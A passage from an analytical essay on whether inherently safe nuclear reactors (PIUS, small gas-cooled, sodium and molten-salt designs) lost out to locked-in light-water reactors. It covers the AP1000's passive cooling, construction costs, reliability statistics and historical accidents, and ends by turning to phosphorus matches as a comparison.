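Orders for American reactors had stopped before the accident. Utilities placed the last one in 1978 and had cancelled 58 reactors by 1983, according to *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984). *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (Vine, 2011) attributes the slump partly to the Arab oil embargo, after which growth in American energy use fell from 7 per cent a year to 1 or 2. Because utilities in the 1980s didn't want new reactors of any kind, a safer design could fail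 to sell without being worse than light water.

Weinberg, who had lost his job at Oak Ridge after warning about light-water safety, now led a small energy institute nearby. A private foundation paid the institute to look for a reactor that could better tolerate malfunctions and operator errors. MacPherson, who had run the molten-salt programme, sat on the advisory committee.

The group traced the LWR's difficulties to its origin in submarines. A large PWR is very compact, producing about 100 kilowatts per litre of core. If cooling stopped in a 1,000 MW plant, the water would warm by about 30°C a minute even after a scram, so emergency equipment has to start within minutes. The design had appealed to the Navy for its simplicity, but by the 1980s it was "festooned with safety systems". Proving that these systems would work was difficult. The 1972 hearings on emergency cooling lasted 23 months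 and filled 22,000 pages. Protecting a plant against earthquakes added about $150 million to its cost, much of it for pipe supports that often failed and could leave the pipes too stiff to expand safely as they warmed.

Weinberg and colleagues assumed that high costs, disputes over regulation and public hostility all stemmed from fear of the radioactivity in the core. If so, a reactor whose core couldn't melt would help with all three. Their evidence only partly supports this. Reactors finished before 1981 had cost an average of $587 per kilowatt in 1983 dollars, while those due later in the decade would cost $1,100 to $3,500 or more. The group attributed most of the increase to low labour productivity, high interest rates and slow construction. They could link it to safety only indirectly, because safety made plants so complicated to build.

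They did not think that existing reactors were dangerous. They estimated that changes since Three Mile Island had already made a core melt three to six times less likely. But people could dispute any calculation of such a small probability, and nuclear power might spread to less competent utilities or to countries at risk of war. The group recommended building a prototype of about 100 MW, for roughly $500 million, to find out whether a forgiving reactor was practical and affordable.

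### PIUS

Their preferred candidate was PIUS, short for Process Inherent Ultimate Safety. The Swedish manufacturer ASEA-ATOM began designing it in 1979 in response to Sweden's moratorium on nuclear power. The company wanted a light-water reactor that would stay safe for at least a week without emergency machinery or human action.

PIUS is a PWR at the bottom of a deep pool inside a concrete pressure vessel. The pool water is cold and contains a lot of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The core sits at the foot of a pipe about 30 metres tall, which is open to the pool at both ends, with no valves to close the openings. At each opening, hot reactor water and cold pool water meet in bundles of narrow tubes called density locks, where the lighter hot water rests on the heavier cold water and hardly mixes with it.

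Left to itself, the hot water would rise through the pipe like air in a chimney and draw pool water in underneath. The pressure driving this flow is

Δ*p* = (*ρ*꜀ − *ρ*ₕ)*gh*

where *ρ*꜀ and *ρ*ₕ are the densities of the cold and hot water, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the hot column. With the pool at 50°C and the reactor water at 270°C, the densities differ by about 220 kilograms per cubic metre. Over 30 metres that gives roughly 0.6 of an atmosphere, close to the half atmosphere that Weinberg's group reported.

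In normal operation, pumps send the reactor water through the steam generators and back up through the core. Operators set the pumps so that friction in the core and pipe exactly offsets this pressure difference, and no water flows through the openings. If the pumps stop, the balance fails and pool water flows into the core. Boron in the pool water stops the chain reaction, and the flow carries away the decay heat. Overheating also draws in pool water, because hotter water is lighter, which increases the pressure difference.

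In the IAEA's scheme, this is category B passive safety, which involves moving fluid but no moving parts. *Reviewing the PIUS reactor design with failure modes effects and criticality analysis*, a study involving Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a 600 MW version with no control rods and no active emergency cooling.

A week of protection seems plausible. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) gives a heat output of 2,000 MW and a vessel cavity of 3,300 cubic metres. If the cavity held 3,000 tonnes of water at 50°C, heating it to boiling at the reactor's working pressure would absorb three to four days of decay heat. Boiling would absorb more, and a fire engine could then top up the pool. Several dozen experts looked for a credible accident or act of sabotage that would seriously damage the core and didn't find one.

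They had doubts about how PIUS would operate and what it would cost. The boundary between hot and cold water depended on so many factors that the computer model was complicated and its accuracy uncertain. A reactor designed to shut down when something fails might also shut down when nothing was seriously wrong, and only a working plant could show how often this would happen. Engineers would have to repair equipment under deep water. The concrete vessel, 43 metres high with walls 7 metres thick in the 1989 design, would also be expensive, though leaving out the usual emergency systems would save money.

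ASEA-ATOM then built a test loop with electric heaters in place of fuel, and Reisch (2007), in *Unusual Concepts of Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that it confirmed the basic behaviour. Pind, in *The SECURE Reactor Concepts*, described a related low-temperature reactor for heating cities as ready for the market. Nobody built either reactor. The Swedish policy that had prompted the design also removed its most likely first customer, and no other country paid for a prototype. PIUS is therefore good evidence that a reactor could be designed around a very different safety concept, but weak evidence that it would have made a good power station.

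### Lidsky and the small modular reactors

In March 1986, a month before the Chernobyl accident, Scientific American's *Rethinking Nuclear Power* proposed starting again with small, factory-made reactors. After the accident, Time's *A Chernobyl-Proof Reactor?* brought the subject to general readers. In *Le principe de la sûreté intrinsèque*, Pedersen warned that further accidents on the scale of Chernobyl could put the future of nuclear power in doubt, and presented PIUS as the answer to this political danger.

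Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most combative case for inherently safe reactors in *Safe Nuclear Power*, published in The New Republic in December 1987. LWRs rely on defence in depth, or several layers of backup equipment. Lidsky objected that no experiment could prove these layers would work, because testers would have to disable them in one combination after another and risk a meltdown each time. He preferred small gas-cooled reactors, whose size and coated fuel would keep them from overheating even if all their cooling failed. A regulator could switch off the cooling of a real plant and license the design on the result, much as aviation authorities test an airliner with an engine shut down.

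This is a strong argument about evidence, and it doesn't depend on estimates of accident probabilities. Lidsky was less careful about the reactors themselves. He claimed that they would produce electricity at less than half the cost of the LWRs then coming into service, but China's HTR-PM has not come close to that saving. The prototype he cited, which had run since 1967, was evidently the German AVR, whose core ran hotter than expected.

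Lidsky thought the industry resisted because selling a safer reactor would imply that the existing ones weren't safe enough. He also thought companies would lose the value of their designs, and senior engineers would have to admit that their life's work needed replacing. Weinberg's group had worried about the same implication and took care to deny it. Arthur's model leaves out this form of lock-in, in which the incumbent's sellers have a reason to avoid even discussing a rival's main advantage.

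General Electric offered a sodium-cooled alternative called PRISM. It combined small factory-made modules with the metal fuel and sodium pool of EBR-II, and air flowing past the outside of the vessel would remove the decay heat. Federal support for PRISM ended along with the Integral Fast Reactor program, but Natrium retains much of the design.

### What the utilities asked for

The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, interviewed 57 managers, operators and maintenance staff at 11 companies in the early 1980s. Weinberg and colleagues report that the interviewees believed their reactors were safe but found them too complicated. They said regulators kept adding equipment without coordinating it, which made plants harder to run and possibly less safe. They also thought reactors of 1,200 to 1,300 MW were too large and responded too quickly when something went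 wrong.

Utility executives wanted simpler and safer plants too, and Vine writes that they would accept higher construction costs for more reliable plants. But they wanted these plants to be light-water reactors with passive safety systems, and they rejected every radical departure from proven technology.

The utilities turned these preferences into a programme for advanced light-water reactors and a long specification called the Utility Requirements Document. The specification set a maximum core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per reactor-year. Passive plants also had to protect their cores for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power. Designers had to rely on proven technology so that a buyer wouldn't have to wait for a prototype.

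This was sensible for each utility, since its customers and shareholders would pay for a failed experiment. But together, these decisions excluded any design without an operating record, and no design could acquire a record without orders. Cowan's slot-machine comparison describes the same trap. A passive LWR avoided it by keeping the familiar fuel, steam generators and suppliers. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1989), passive safety also attracted operators because it allowed a much simpler plant with fewer valves and pumps.

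Licensing rules also favoured the incumbent. Lester (2016), in *A Roadmap for U.S. Nuclear Energy Innovation*, estimates that the developer of a radically different reactor might spend a billion dollars or more on licensing without knowing the outcome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission got about 90 per cent of its budget from the owners of existing plants, most of whom had no interest in paying for new rules that would help other developers' reactors.

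### How an AP1000 copes with a broken pipe

Westinghouse designed the 600 MW AP600 to meet the utilities' requirements. The IAEA's *Design and development status of small and medium reactor systems 1995* (1996) lists it at the detailed design stage and PIUS at the earlier basic design stage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the AP600 in 1999, but it was too expensive for its size and nobody ordered one. Westinghouse then enlarged it to about 1,100 MW as the AP1000. The IAEA had warned in its survey that passive systems would be harder, "if not impossible", to engineer on large reactors, but the AP1000 showed that they were at least possible at that size.

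If a pipe breaks in an AP1000, the main stages are as follows:

1. Pressure falls, and the control system scrams the reactor and stops the main pumps. Valves open under two tanks of cold borated water that stand above the core at reactor pressure, and the water sinks into the reactor vessel. These valves open by themselves if they lose power.
2. As the two tanks drain, more valves open in three steps and deliberately release steam from the reactor. This lowers the pressure so that other sources of water can reach the core.
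3. Once the pressure drops below about 50 atmospheres, compressed nitrogen pushes in water from two further tanks through check valves. In a large break this happens almost at once.
4. When the first two tanks are nearly empty, small explosive charges open a final set of large valves. The pressure in the reactor falls almost to that of the surrounding containment building.
5. Gravity can now drain a tank of about 2,000 tonnes into the reactor.
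6. Water collects in the bottom of the containment until it is deep enough to flow back into the reactor. It boils, and the steam condenses on the containment's cold steel wall and runs down to be used again.
7. A tank on the roof wets the outside of the steel wall, and air rising past it carries the heat away.

The roof tank holds nearly 3,000 tonnes of water, enough for 72 hours of cooling. Evaporating it all in that time would remove more than 25 MW on average, while the core's decay heat would average about 20 MW. After three days, staff have to refill the tank with small pumps, at first using water stored on the site.

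The reactor could therefore have coped with the first three days of a blackout like Fukushima's. If the pipes are intact, a heat exchanger in the large indoor tank removes the decay heat by natural circulation. The valves that let water flow through it also open when they lose power. But after a pipe break, the explosive valves need a signal and battery power to open. This puts them in the IAEA's category D, whereas PIUS doesn't need any valve to open.

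### The calculated risk

Westinghouse's calculations suggest that these changes make core damage about a hundred times less likely than in the plants then operating. The last column shows how often, on average, core damage would occur in a fleet of 400 such reactors.

| Plant or target | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | One event in a fleet of 400 every |
|---|---|---|
| American regulator's goal | 1 in 10,000 | 25 years |
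| Plants operating when Westinghouse designed the AP1000 | about 1 in 20,000 | 50 years |
| Utility Requirements Document | 1 in 100,000 | 250 years |
| Sizewell B, 1980s design | about 1 in 900,000 | 2,300 years |
| AP1000 | about 1 in 2 million | 5,000 years |

The AP1000 figure comes from Westinghouse, which sells the reactor. It excludes earthquakes, for which the company checked safety margins instead of calculating a frequency. A fleet of 400 AP1000s would have to run for thousands of years to test the figure.

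Active systems can also achieve such a low calculated risk. Britain's Sizewell B used extra pumps, diesel generators and control systems, and Weinberg's group put its calculated risk at about a hundredth of a typical American plant's. Those additions raised the estimated construction cost by about 20 per cent. On paper, then, the passive approach was attractive mainly because it might provide similar safety for less money.

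### Vogtle, China and the order book

The savings did not appear at Vogtle, in Georgia. The first two American AP1000s were supposed to start there in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and that year the owners of two more units in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

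Vogtle cost nearly $16,000 per kilowatt. The most expensive reactors in Weinberg's 1984 range would cost about $11,000 per kilowatt after inflation, although the two figures may not treat interest in the same way. The AP1000 needs far fewer safety-related pumps, valves and pipes than an older PWR, so simplifying the safety systems wasn't enough to make a plant cheap. The builders started with unfinished drawings, received faulty factory-made modules and had to train a workforce that hadn't built a new reactor for decades. These problems support the part of Weinberg's evidence in which labour and delays caused the high costs.

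China's first four AP1000s, at Sanmen and Haiyang, also went over budget but cost far less than Vogtle. Sanmen 1 was due in 2013 and entered service in 2018, partly because the main coolant pumps failed during testing. The plant needs those pumps to generate electricity, although its passive systems work without them in an emergency. China didn't start building another reactor of this standard design until 2022.

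By June 2026 Westinghouse counted six AP1000s in operation, 14 under construction and five more under contract, with most of the construction in China. The American government has conditionally offered loans towards equipment for ten more in the United States. *Westinghouse updates* (2026) gives the value of the loans as $17.5 billion and the target for starting construction as 2030. Poland plans three units and Bulgaria two. These plans could make the AP1000 the first passive reactor built in large numbers, but many still depend on financing.

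### Failure or adoption

Park (2012), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The fate of PIUS fits this view, as does the slow arrival of passive light-water reactors. The first AP1000 began operating 39 years after Three Mile Island, and only six are running in a world fleet of more than 400 reactors.

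On the other hand, the movement persuaded a leading light-water manufacturer to adopt one of its main aims. The manufacturer's AP1000 can survive days without power or operators. France and Germany instead developed their European Pressurized Water Reactor by extending defence in depth, as Ruess and Watteau describe in *Recent Development in Engineered or Inherent Safety*. In *New Life for Nuclear Power* (2003), Weinberg still believed that inherently safe designs would continue to evolve, but he had come to expect incremental change to dominate in the short run.

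The movement's ideas are better described as adopted if the goal was a reactor that could get through a long blackout, but as having failed if the goal was a reactor free of the LWR's characteristic hazards. For premise 1, the case shows that developers of a locked-in technology can adopt a rival design's best feature. This may provide some of the safety benefit even though the rival itself is never adopted, but only in a form that suits the incumbent.

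The AP1000 still has the hazards of a compact core in a high-pressure steel vessel and of fuel cladding that can produce hydrogen. To manage them, it has igniters meant to burn off hydrogen before it can build up, and operators can flood the space around the vessel to keep a melted core inside.

The industry also gave up Lidsky's licensing test. Engineers checked the AP600's emergency cooling on scaled-down rigs in the United States, Italy and Japan, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The tests provided good evidence for the computer models, but the prediction that a full-sized AP1000 would survive a major pipe break still depends on those models.

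## Were the alternatives safer than light-water reactors?

Small gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors have survived losses of cooling that few large light-water reactors could withstand. This supports premise 2, that a safer alternative existed or was within reach. But a reactor's safety depends not only on how likely its fuel is to overheat and how much radioactivity would then escape, but also on the dose workers receive during routine maintenance, who could divert the fuel to make weapons, and how safely the waste can be stored for a very long time.

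The table compares three rival reactor families with a large LWR of the kind now operating. The judgements rest on the tests already described and on two sceptical reviews, one by Lyman and the other, *Review of Generation IV Nuclear Energy Systems* (2015), by IRSN, then the French state's technical institute for nuclear safety. The row on workers is the least certain because few plants of the rival types have run.

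| Question | Sodium-cooled fast reactor | Small high-temperature gas-cooled reactor | Molten-salt reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the fuel survive a long blackout? | Probably better, with metal fuel | Better | Unclear; depends on cooling the drain tank |
| Could a power surge run away? | Worse in a large core, if the sodium boils | Similar; a water leak can add reactivity | Better in theory |
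| How much radioactivity could escape? | Unclear; low pressure, but sodium burns | Unclear; good fuel, but often no leak-tight building | Unclear; low pressure, but gases leave the fuel |
| What dose do workers get? | Probably similar, leaving aside fuel recycling | Probably lower, though dust complicates repairs | Probably higher; fuel contaminates pumps and pipes |
| Could someone divert the fuel for weapons? | Worse, especially with recycling | Somewhat worse | Worse |
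| How much waste is there? | Less long-lived waste, but only with recycling | A larger volume | Less long-lived waste in theory |

The safety ranking depends on which risk is compared. Small gas-cooled reactors do best in a blackout, while an LWR whose owner never separates plutonium from the spent fuel poses the least risk of contributing to weapons. Older alternatives also have mixed records. For example, workers at British gas-cooled reactors have generally received lower radiation doses than workers at LWRs, but tritium adds to doses at heavy-water plants.

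### Lyman's ratings and the replies

Lyman, a physicist, directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He compared the alternatives with LWRs on safety and security, weapons risk, and "sustainability", meaning waste and efficient use of uranium. He gave sustainability the least weight and counted an improvement in it only if it was about tenfold or more. He left out cost. His safety ratings are qualitative because nobody has studied the alternatives' risks as rigorously as those of LWRs.

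The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better Than Current Reactors* (2021), a press release, quotes him as calling sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors "significantly worse" than LWRs on safety and security. Apart from fire, his main objection to sodium is that boiling can increase the reactor's power. Neutrons lose a little energy each time they hit a sodium nucleus. When bubbles replace the liquid, the neutrons stay faster and cause more fissions in plutonium, and each fission releases more neutrons. Bubbles also let more neutrons escape from the core, which lowers reactivity. In a small core, the escape of neutrons usually has the larger effect, so boiling reduces the power, but in a large core the faster neutrons usually have the larger effect and boiling raises it.

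Lyman (2021), in *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, lists the boiling effect as negative for EBR-II but positive for Natrium, which would produce 13 times as much heat. He quotes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who reviewed General Electric's PRISM in the 1990s. They would call its response passively safe only if the sodium stayed below boiling, and they expected a severe power surge if it boiled throughout the core after a failure to scram. Lyman lists only electromagnetic pumps for Natrium. These have no spinning parts, so they need another store of energy to provide the slow coastdown that the EBR-II tests relied on.

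A designer can flatten the core so that more neutrons escape. But the reactor then breeds less fuel, and its control rods have to hold back more reactivity, so it becomes more dangerous if a rod is accidentally ejected.

Lyman thought there was too little information to rate the safety of gas-cooled reactors. He thinks X-energy's 200 MW modules could exceed the TRISO fuel particles' limit of about 1,600°C if they lost their helium coolant. Researchers in Idaho also had to end a recent fuel test early because the particles were releasing too much radioactivity. Lyman worries most about designers who use the fuel to justify omitting a leak-tight containment, since this could cancel the fuel's benefit.

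He writes that an interruption of cooling could destroy a molten-salt reactor plant within minutes. The fuel also constantly gives off radioactive gases, including xenon, some of which soon decays into caesium-137, the isotope that contaminated large areas around Chernobyl and Fukushima. Some radioactivity therefore leaves the salt in normal operation, which qualifies MacPherson's argument that there is little pressure to drive it out.

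Kurt Smithpeters (2022) replied to Lyman in a self-published review, *Advanced isn't always better, but that's no reason to burn down the library*. He began with a chart of advanced reactors already operating or under construction. The chart shows that people can build these reactors, which Lyman doesn't deny, but it gives little evidence about their safety.

Till and Chang at Argonne had earlier made the strongest laboratory case for sodium. Lyman objects to a popular version of it on the PRISM website, in which the metal core expands as it heats and the reactor simply shuts itself down. He argues that this expansion only makes up for the weaker capture of neutrons by uranium-238 in metal fuel, and that operators would still need control rods to shut the reactor down completely. He is right about the rods, since reactivity would return as the core cooled. But his point about expansion doesn't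 answer Till and Chang's main argument, which rests on metal fuel running much cooler than oxide.

Lyman's ratings also share a weakness with the claims he criticizes, because data too sparse to show that a large sodium reactor is safer than an LWR are probably too sparse to show that it is significantly worse. His case for building prototypes before commercial sales is stronger. In the 1990s the Commission's staff wanted a gas-cooled prototype built at an isolated site before certifying the design, but nobody built one.

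The dispute about weapons has continued separately. The American Nuclear Society (2024) published an open letter objecting to an article in *Science* by Lyman and four other scientists about the weapons potential of the more highly enriched uranium that Natrium and X-energy's reactors need. The National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) also covers weapons risks and waste, as Congress had asked, so it is less relevant to the chance of an accident.

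### A harder comparison

IRSN held the alternatives to a higher standard than Lyman, who mostly compared them with LWRs in general. France's nuclear safety authority wanted any new generation of reactors to be significantly safer than the European Pressurized Water Reactor then under construction at Flamanville.

IRSN thought a sodium-cooled reactor could probably match the Flamanville design on safety, but it couldn't tell whether one could do significantly better. The sodium normally stays about 300 degrees below boiling, which gives operators several hours to respond to a loss of cooling. But the reactor's structure might fail before the sodium boiled, so not all of that margin is usable.

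The very-high-temperature gas-cooled reactor was the only one of six designs that IRSN thought might be significantly safer. It could shed its decay heat without any active system. But this works only at low power, so IRSN thought it very unlikely that such reactors would replace France's large plants. The possible safety advantage came from the gas-cooled reactors of the 1980s. Raising the helium temperature to around 1,000°C, as the newer design proposed, added no safety and made suitable materials harder to find.

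The other fast reactors did less well. Lead doesn't react violently with air or water, but it corrodes steel and can freeze in the pipes. A gas-cooled fast reactor packs a lot of power into a core whose coolant stores very little heat, so it would need active cooling soon after shutdown and give operators less time to respond than a modern LWR.

IRSN thought molten-salt reactors would in theory run very stably, but that their safety would depend mainly on the drains. It also predicted that nobody would build even an experimental one before 2050. China started one in 2023, so IRSN was far too pessimistic about timing, although a 2 MW experiment doesn't resolve its questions about safety.

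Lyman and IRSN agree that small gas-cooled reactors have the strongest case for being safer than light-water reactors (LWRs). They differ on sodium-cooled reactors, partly because IRSN asked how safe one could be with good protection against fires and power surges. Lyman accepts that engineers can add this protection but points out that it costs money and that LWRs don't need it.

IRSN attributed the mixed results to the designers' goals. Designers had chosen many of these reactors to save uranium or reduce waste, which led them to use high temperatures and toxic or corrosive coolants. Both features can make a reactor harder to protect.

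### Four sodium accidents

In November 1955, operators of Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I) in Idaho deliberately stopped its coolant flow to study an instability. The fuel rods bowed inwards as they heated, which brought the fuel closer together and raised the reactivity. An operator pressed the button for a slow shutdown instead of an emergency one, and nearly half the core melted before someone corrected the mistake. Nobody was hurt. Engineers gave the next core stiffer supports, and the instability disappeared.

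At the Sodium Reactor Experiment near Los Angeles in July 1959, an oily liquid that cooled a pump seal leaked into the sodium. The liquid broke down in the heat and left a residue that blocked coolant channels. Operators noticed odd temperatures and an unexplained power surge, but they kept running the reactor on and off for about two weeks before finding that 13 of its 43 fuel elements were damaged. Radioactive gas escaped into the air, and people still disagree about how much.

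Fermi 1, near Detroit, had a similar blockage in October 1966. A zirconium plate broke loose at the bottom of the vessel and cut off the coolant flow to some of the fuel, and two assemblies partly melted. Designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure, to help spread out any melted fuel. Very little radioactivity left the plant, but the reactor didn't restart until 1970 and closed in 1972.

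In December 1995, flowing sodium shook a thermometer casing in the secondary loop of Japan's Monju reactor until the casing snapped, and more than 600 kilograms of sodium leaked out and burned. The accident didn't damage any fuel and the sodium wasn't radioactive, but the operator concealed video of the damage, which caused a scandal. Monju restarted in 2010, stopped that year after a refuelling machine fell into the vessel, and never ran again. In 2016, the government decided to scrap it.

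Of the four accidents, only Monju's came directly from sodium's chemistry. It did the least radiological harm but kept its reactor shut the longest. Debris can block the channels of a water-cooled reactor too, but the loose plate at Fermi 1 was harder to find because sodium is opaque. None of these accidents caused anything like the contamination around Fukushima, but the reactors were much smaller and contained far less radioactive material.

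In *“New” Nuclear Reactors, Same Old Story* (2009), Amory Lovins, a longtime critic of nuclear power, counts 22 sodium-cooled reactors with reasonably complete histories. More than half had leaks, and four had fuel damage. That record is poor, but many of these reactors were experiments, and light-water reactors had a fatal accident at the same stage. In January 1961, three operators died at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, when one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand and the power surged.

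### Why a passive system can fail

Passive cooling can fail even though gravity is reliable, because the flow gravity drives may be too weak to cool the core or may go the wrong way. Until fairly recently, according to the IAEA, people assumed that the physical principles behind many passive systems couldn't fail.

In a natural-circulation loop, fluid rises where it is heated and sinks where it is cooled. The flow settles at the rate where the difference in weight between the hot and cold columns just overcomes friction. If friction grows with the square of the flow, a simple balance gives

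*W*³ = *gρβhQ* / (*cR*)

where *W* is the mass of fluid flowing per second, *Q* is the heat to remove, *h* is the height of the cooler above the core, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The fluid has density *ρ*, expands by a fraction *β* per degree and stores heat *c* per kilogram per degree. *R* is the resistance of the loop, defined so that friction uses up a pressure of *RW*².

Because of the cube, errors in the estimated resistance have a fairly small effect on the loop. If the resistance is double the estimate, the flow is only 21 per cent lower than predicted and the fluid's temperature rise is 26 per cent higher. But a predicted rise of 300°C would then become 378°C, which is too much if the design had a margin of only 50 degrees.

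Weak driving forces cause more trouble when the fluid can flow along several routes. In a column of helium 10 metres tall at 70 atmospheres, with gas at 750°C on the hot side and 250°C on the cold side, the difference in weight produces a driving pressure of only about 300 pascals, or 0.3 per cent of an atmosphere. If the helium leaks out until its pressure is down to one atmosphere, the driving pressure falls to about 4 pascals. A powerful blower can push gas through the core despite small differences between routes, but with natural circulation those differences can determine where the gas flows.

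In an MIT thesis, *Calculating failure probabilities of passive systems during transients*, Mackay (2007) modelled a helium-cooled fast reactor with two passive loops for removing decay heat. When both ran, the gas met less resistance in the second loop's heat exchanger than in the core, so it flowed around the two loops and bypassed the core. A designer who modelled one loop and doubled the result would have missed this and overestimated the cooling. Mackay then varied the uncertain inputs, judged the chance of failure after a loss of helium to be too high, and identified several design changes. Mackay didn't compare the passive system with an active one that used blowers, so the thesis doesn't show that blowers would have been safer.

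*EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts now estimate such risks. They list the physical quantities that matter, such as friction and heat transfer, and give each a range of likely values. They run a computer model, or a faster approximation to it, with many combinations of these values and count how often cooling is insufficient. They then add the chance that a valve or another part breaks. In some studies, including all the uncertainties changed the estimated reliability by orders of magnitude. Regulators therefore treat such estimates as supporting evidence and look mainly for large safety margins.

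An invented example shows why the shared physics matters. Suppose a plant has three independent pumps, any one of which can cool the core, and each fails one time in 100. All three fail together one time in a million. Suppose another plant uses three passive loops, each with a part that fails only one time in 1,000, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that engineers have misjudged the flow in all of them. The passive system then fails about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the pumps.

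The pumps look so reliable only because the example assumes they fail independently, whereas the flooded generators at Fukushima failed together. If a common cause disabled all three pumps even one time in 1,000, the passive loops would be about ten times as reliable. Neither passive nor active cooling is always better, and the comparison depends on estimates of shared failures, which are hard to check.

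Full-scale tests, such as those at EBR-II and HTR-PM, greatly reduce the chance that engineers have misjudged the physics. Some risk remains because corrosion, dirt or trapped gas may change the coolant flow years later. However, a passive system may lose only part of its cooling, as *Reliability Assessment of Passive Safety Systems for Nuclear Energy Applications* points out. Even a weakened flow could give staff more time to respond.

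### How much an accident-free record can prove

If core-damage accidents happen independently at a steady rate *λ* per reactor-year, the chance of none in *N* reactor-years is *e*^(−*λN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *λN* is about 3. An accident-free record of *N* reactor-years therefore rules out only rates above about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence. To show at that confidence that its rate is below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, a design would need about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years of operation by 400 reactors.

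The table applies this rule to several records. LWRs have had accidents, so their row uses a corresponding formula. It covers commercial plants and counts the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately. All reactor-years are approximate.

| Reactors | Reactor-years | Reactors with melted cores | Highest rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | 16,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,700 |
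| CANDU and its derivatives | More than 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 330 |
| British advanced gas-cooled | 550 | 0 | 1 in 180 |
| Five early high-temperature gas-cooled | 56 | 0 | 1 in 19 |
| EBR-II | 30 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment | 1.5 at full power | Not applicable; no major accident | 2 a year |

The Oak Ridge experiment's record would be unsurprising even if such reactors averaged a major accident every year. Light water is the only type in the table whose cores have melted, but it has the lowest upper limit because it has been used so much more. Wider use therefore gives the incumbent design more evidence about its safety, as well as more improvements.

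Four cores have melted in 16,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, which is five times the rate of one in 20,000 that analysts had calculated for operating American plants. Whether the calculations were far too optimistic depends largely on how one counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima, which were all caused by the same tsunami. If they count as one accident, there have been two accidents, including Three Mile Island. The chance of two or more by now would be about one in five if the calculated rate applied worldwide, so this record doesn't prove the calculations wrong. If the Fukushima meltdowns were three independent failures, the chance of four or more would be only about 1 per cent.

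The two accidents also differed greatly in the harm they did. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept in nearly all the radioactivity. At Fukushima, the containments leaked, more than 150,000 people left their homes, and the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. Core damage frequency alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

A rival design would need about 12,000 accident-free reactor-years to show that it melts down less often than once in 4,000 reactor-years. That would take 100 reactors 120 years, which is too long to wait before choosing a design, and the AP1000's much lower calculated risk would take even longer to prove directly. Tests of particular hazards are more useful. Engineers learned more about how HTR-PM behaves in a blackout from two days of tests than they would have from decades of uneventful operation with the power on.

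### What the evidence supports for each design

Small gas-cooled reactors are the alternative most likely to be safer than the LWRs now operating. They are clearly safer when cooling stops, and probably safer overall if the fuel is good and the building is leak-tight. Contamination like the AVR's is a reason to require a leak-tight building. Their advantage over an AP1000 is smaller, because an AP1000 can also stay safe for three days without power.

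Metal-fuelled sodium reactors survive some losses of cooling better than LWRs do, and they don't need high pressure. However, they have a greater risk of chemical fires, and in large cores the consequences of coolant boiling are worse. Nobody has shown which differences matter more overall, so there is no basis for calling the whole design either "safer" or "significantly worse".

The evidence that molten-salt reactors are safer is even weaker. Their low pressure and rapid negative feedback are advantages, but the off-gas system, the drain tank and the stored salt bring hazards that LWRs don't have. Nobody has operated one at commercial size. PIUS has a good theoretical case, but nobody has built one to test it.

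For premise 2, it matters which designs were available when most utilities settled on light water in the 1960s. The only rivals then approaching commercial size were gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors. Heavy-water reactors with pressure tubes and gas-graphite reactors with concrete vessels avoid the danger of a large steel vessel bursting. But gas-graphite fuel melted at Saint-Laurent, and a CANDU heavy-water reactor gains reactivity when its coolant boils, which an LWR normally doesn't. The operating records can't show that either type was safer overall. The small gas-cooled modules, which have the best claim to be safer, came too late for utilities to choose them in the 1960s.

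## Matches, batteries and programming languages: safer designs that did or did not catch up

In some other industries, safer products have displaced established ones despite arriving late. *Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996), a study of electric cars, lists six things that can help a rival enter a locked-in market: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in users' tastes, a niche market, and new scientific results.

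Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, applies three of these to reactors: crisis, regulation and niches. He expects that a crisis of confidence in light-water reactors would probably end nuclear power altogether rather than lead utilities to adopt another design. He is more hopeful about niches such as industrial heat and desalination.

Cowan and Kline (1996), in *The Implications of Potential “Lock-In” in Markets for Renewable Energy*, explain why the obstacles differ from case to case. Sometimes a switch is worthwhile only if everyone makes it together. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in the 1960s, because no driver could sensibly switch first. A law can solve this problem by setting a date. In other cases the rival technology is underdeveloped and, as in Arthur's model, does not improve because too few buyers choose it. A niche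 market helps if its users press manufacturers to improve the product and the manufacturers keep looking for customers outside the niche.

### Phosphorus matches

Match manufacturers in the nineteenth century used white phosphorus because it ignites easily when rubbed, but it poisoned their workers. Fumes and particles entered the jaw, usually through decayed teeth, and the bone slowly died. Surgeons often had to remove part or all of the jaw, and some patients died. Doctors in Europe reported the first cases in 1845.

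Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, dates the discovery of red phosphorus, a safer material than white phosphorus, to 1845. Manufacturers make it by heating white phosphorus in a closed vessel, and it isn't poisonous when pure. In a safety match, the red phosphorus is on the side of the box instead of the match head. Swedish manufacturers were selling safety matches by the 1850s, but red phosphorus cost more than white, and many customers preferred matches they could strike on a wall or a boot to ones that lit only on the box.

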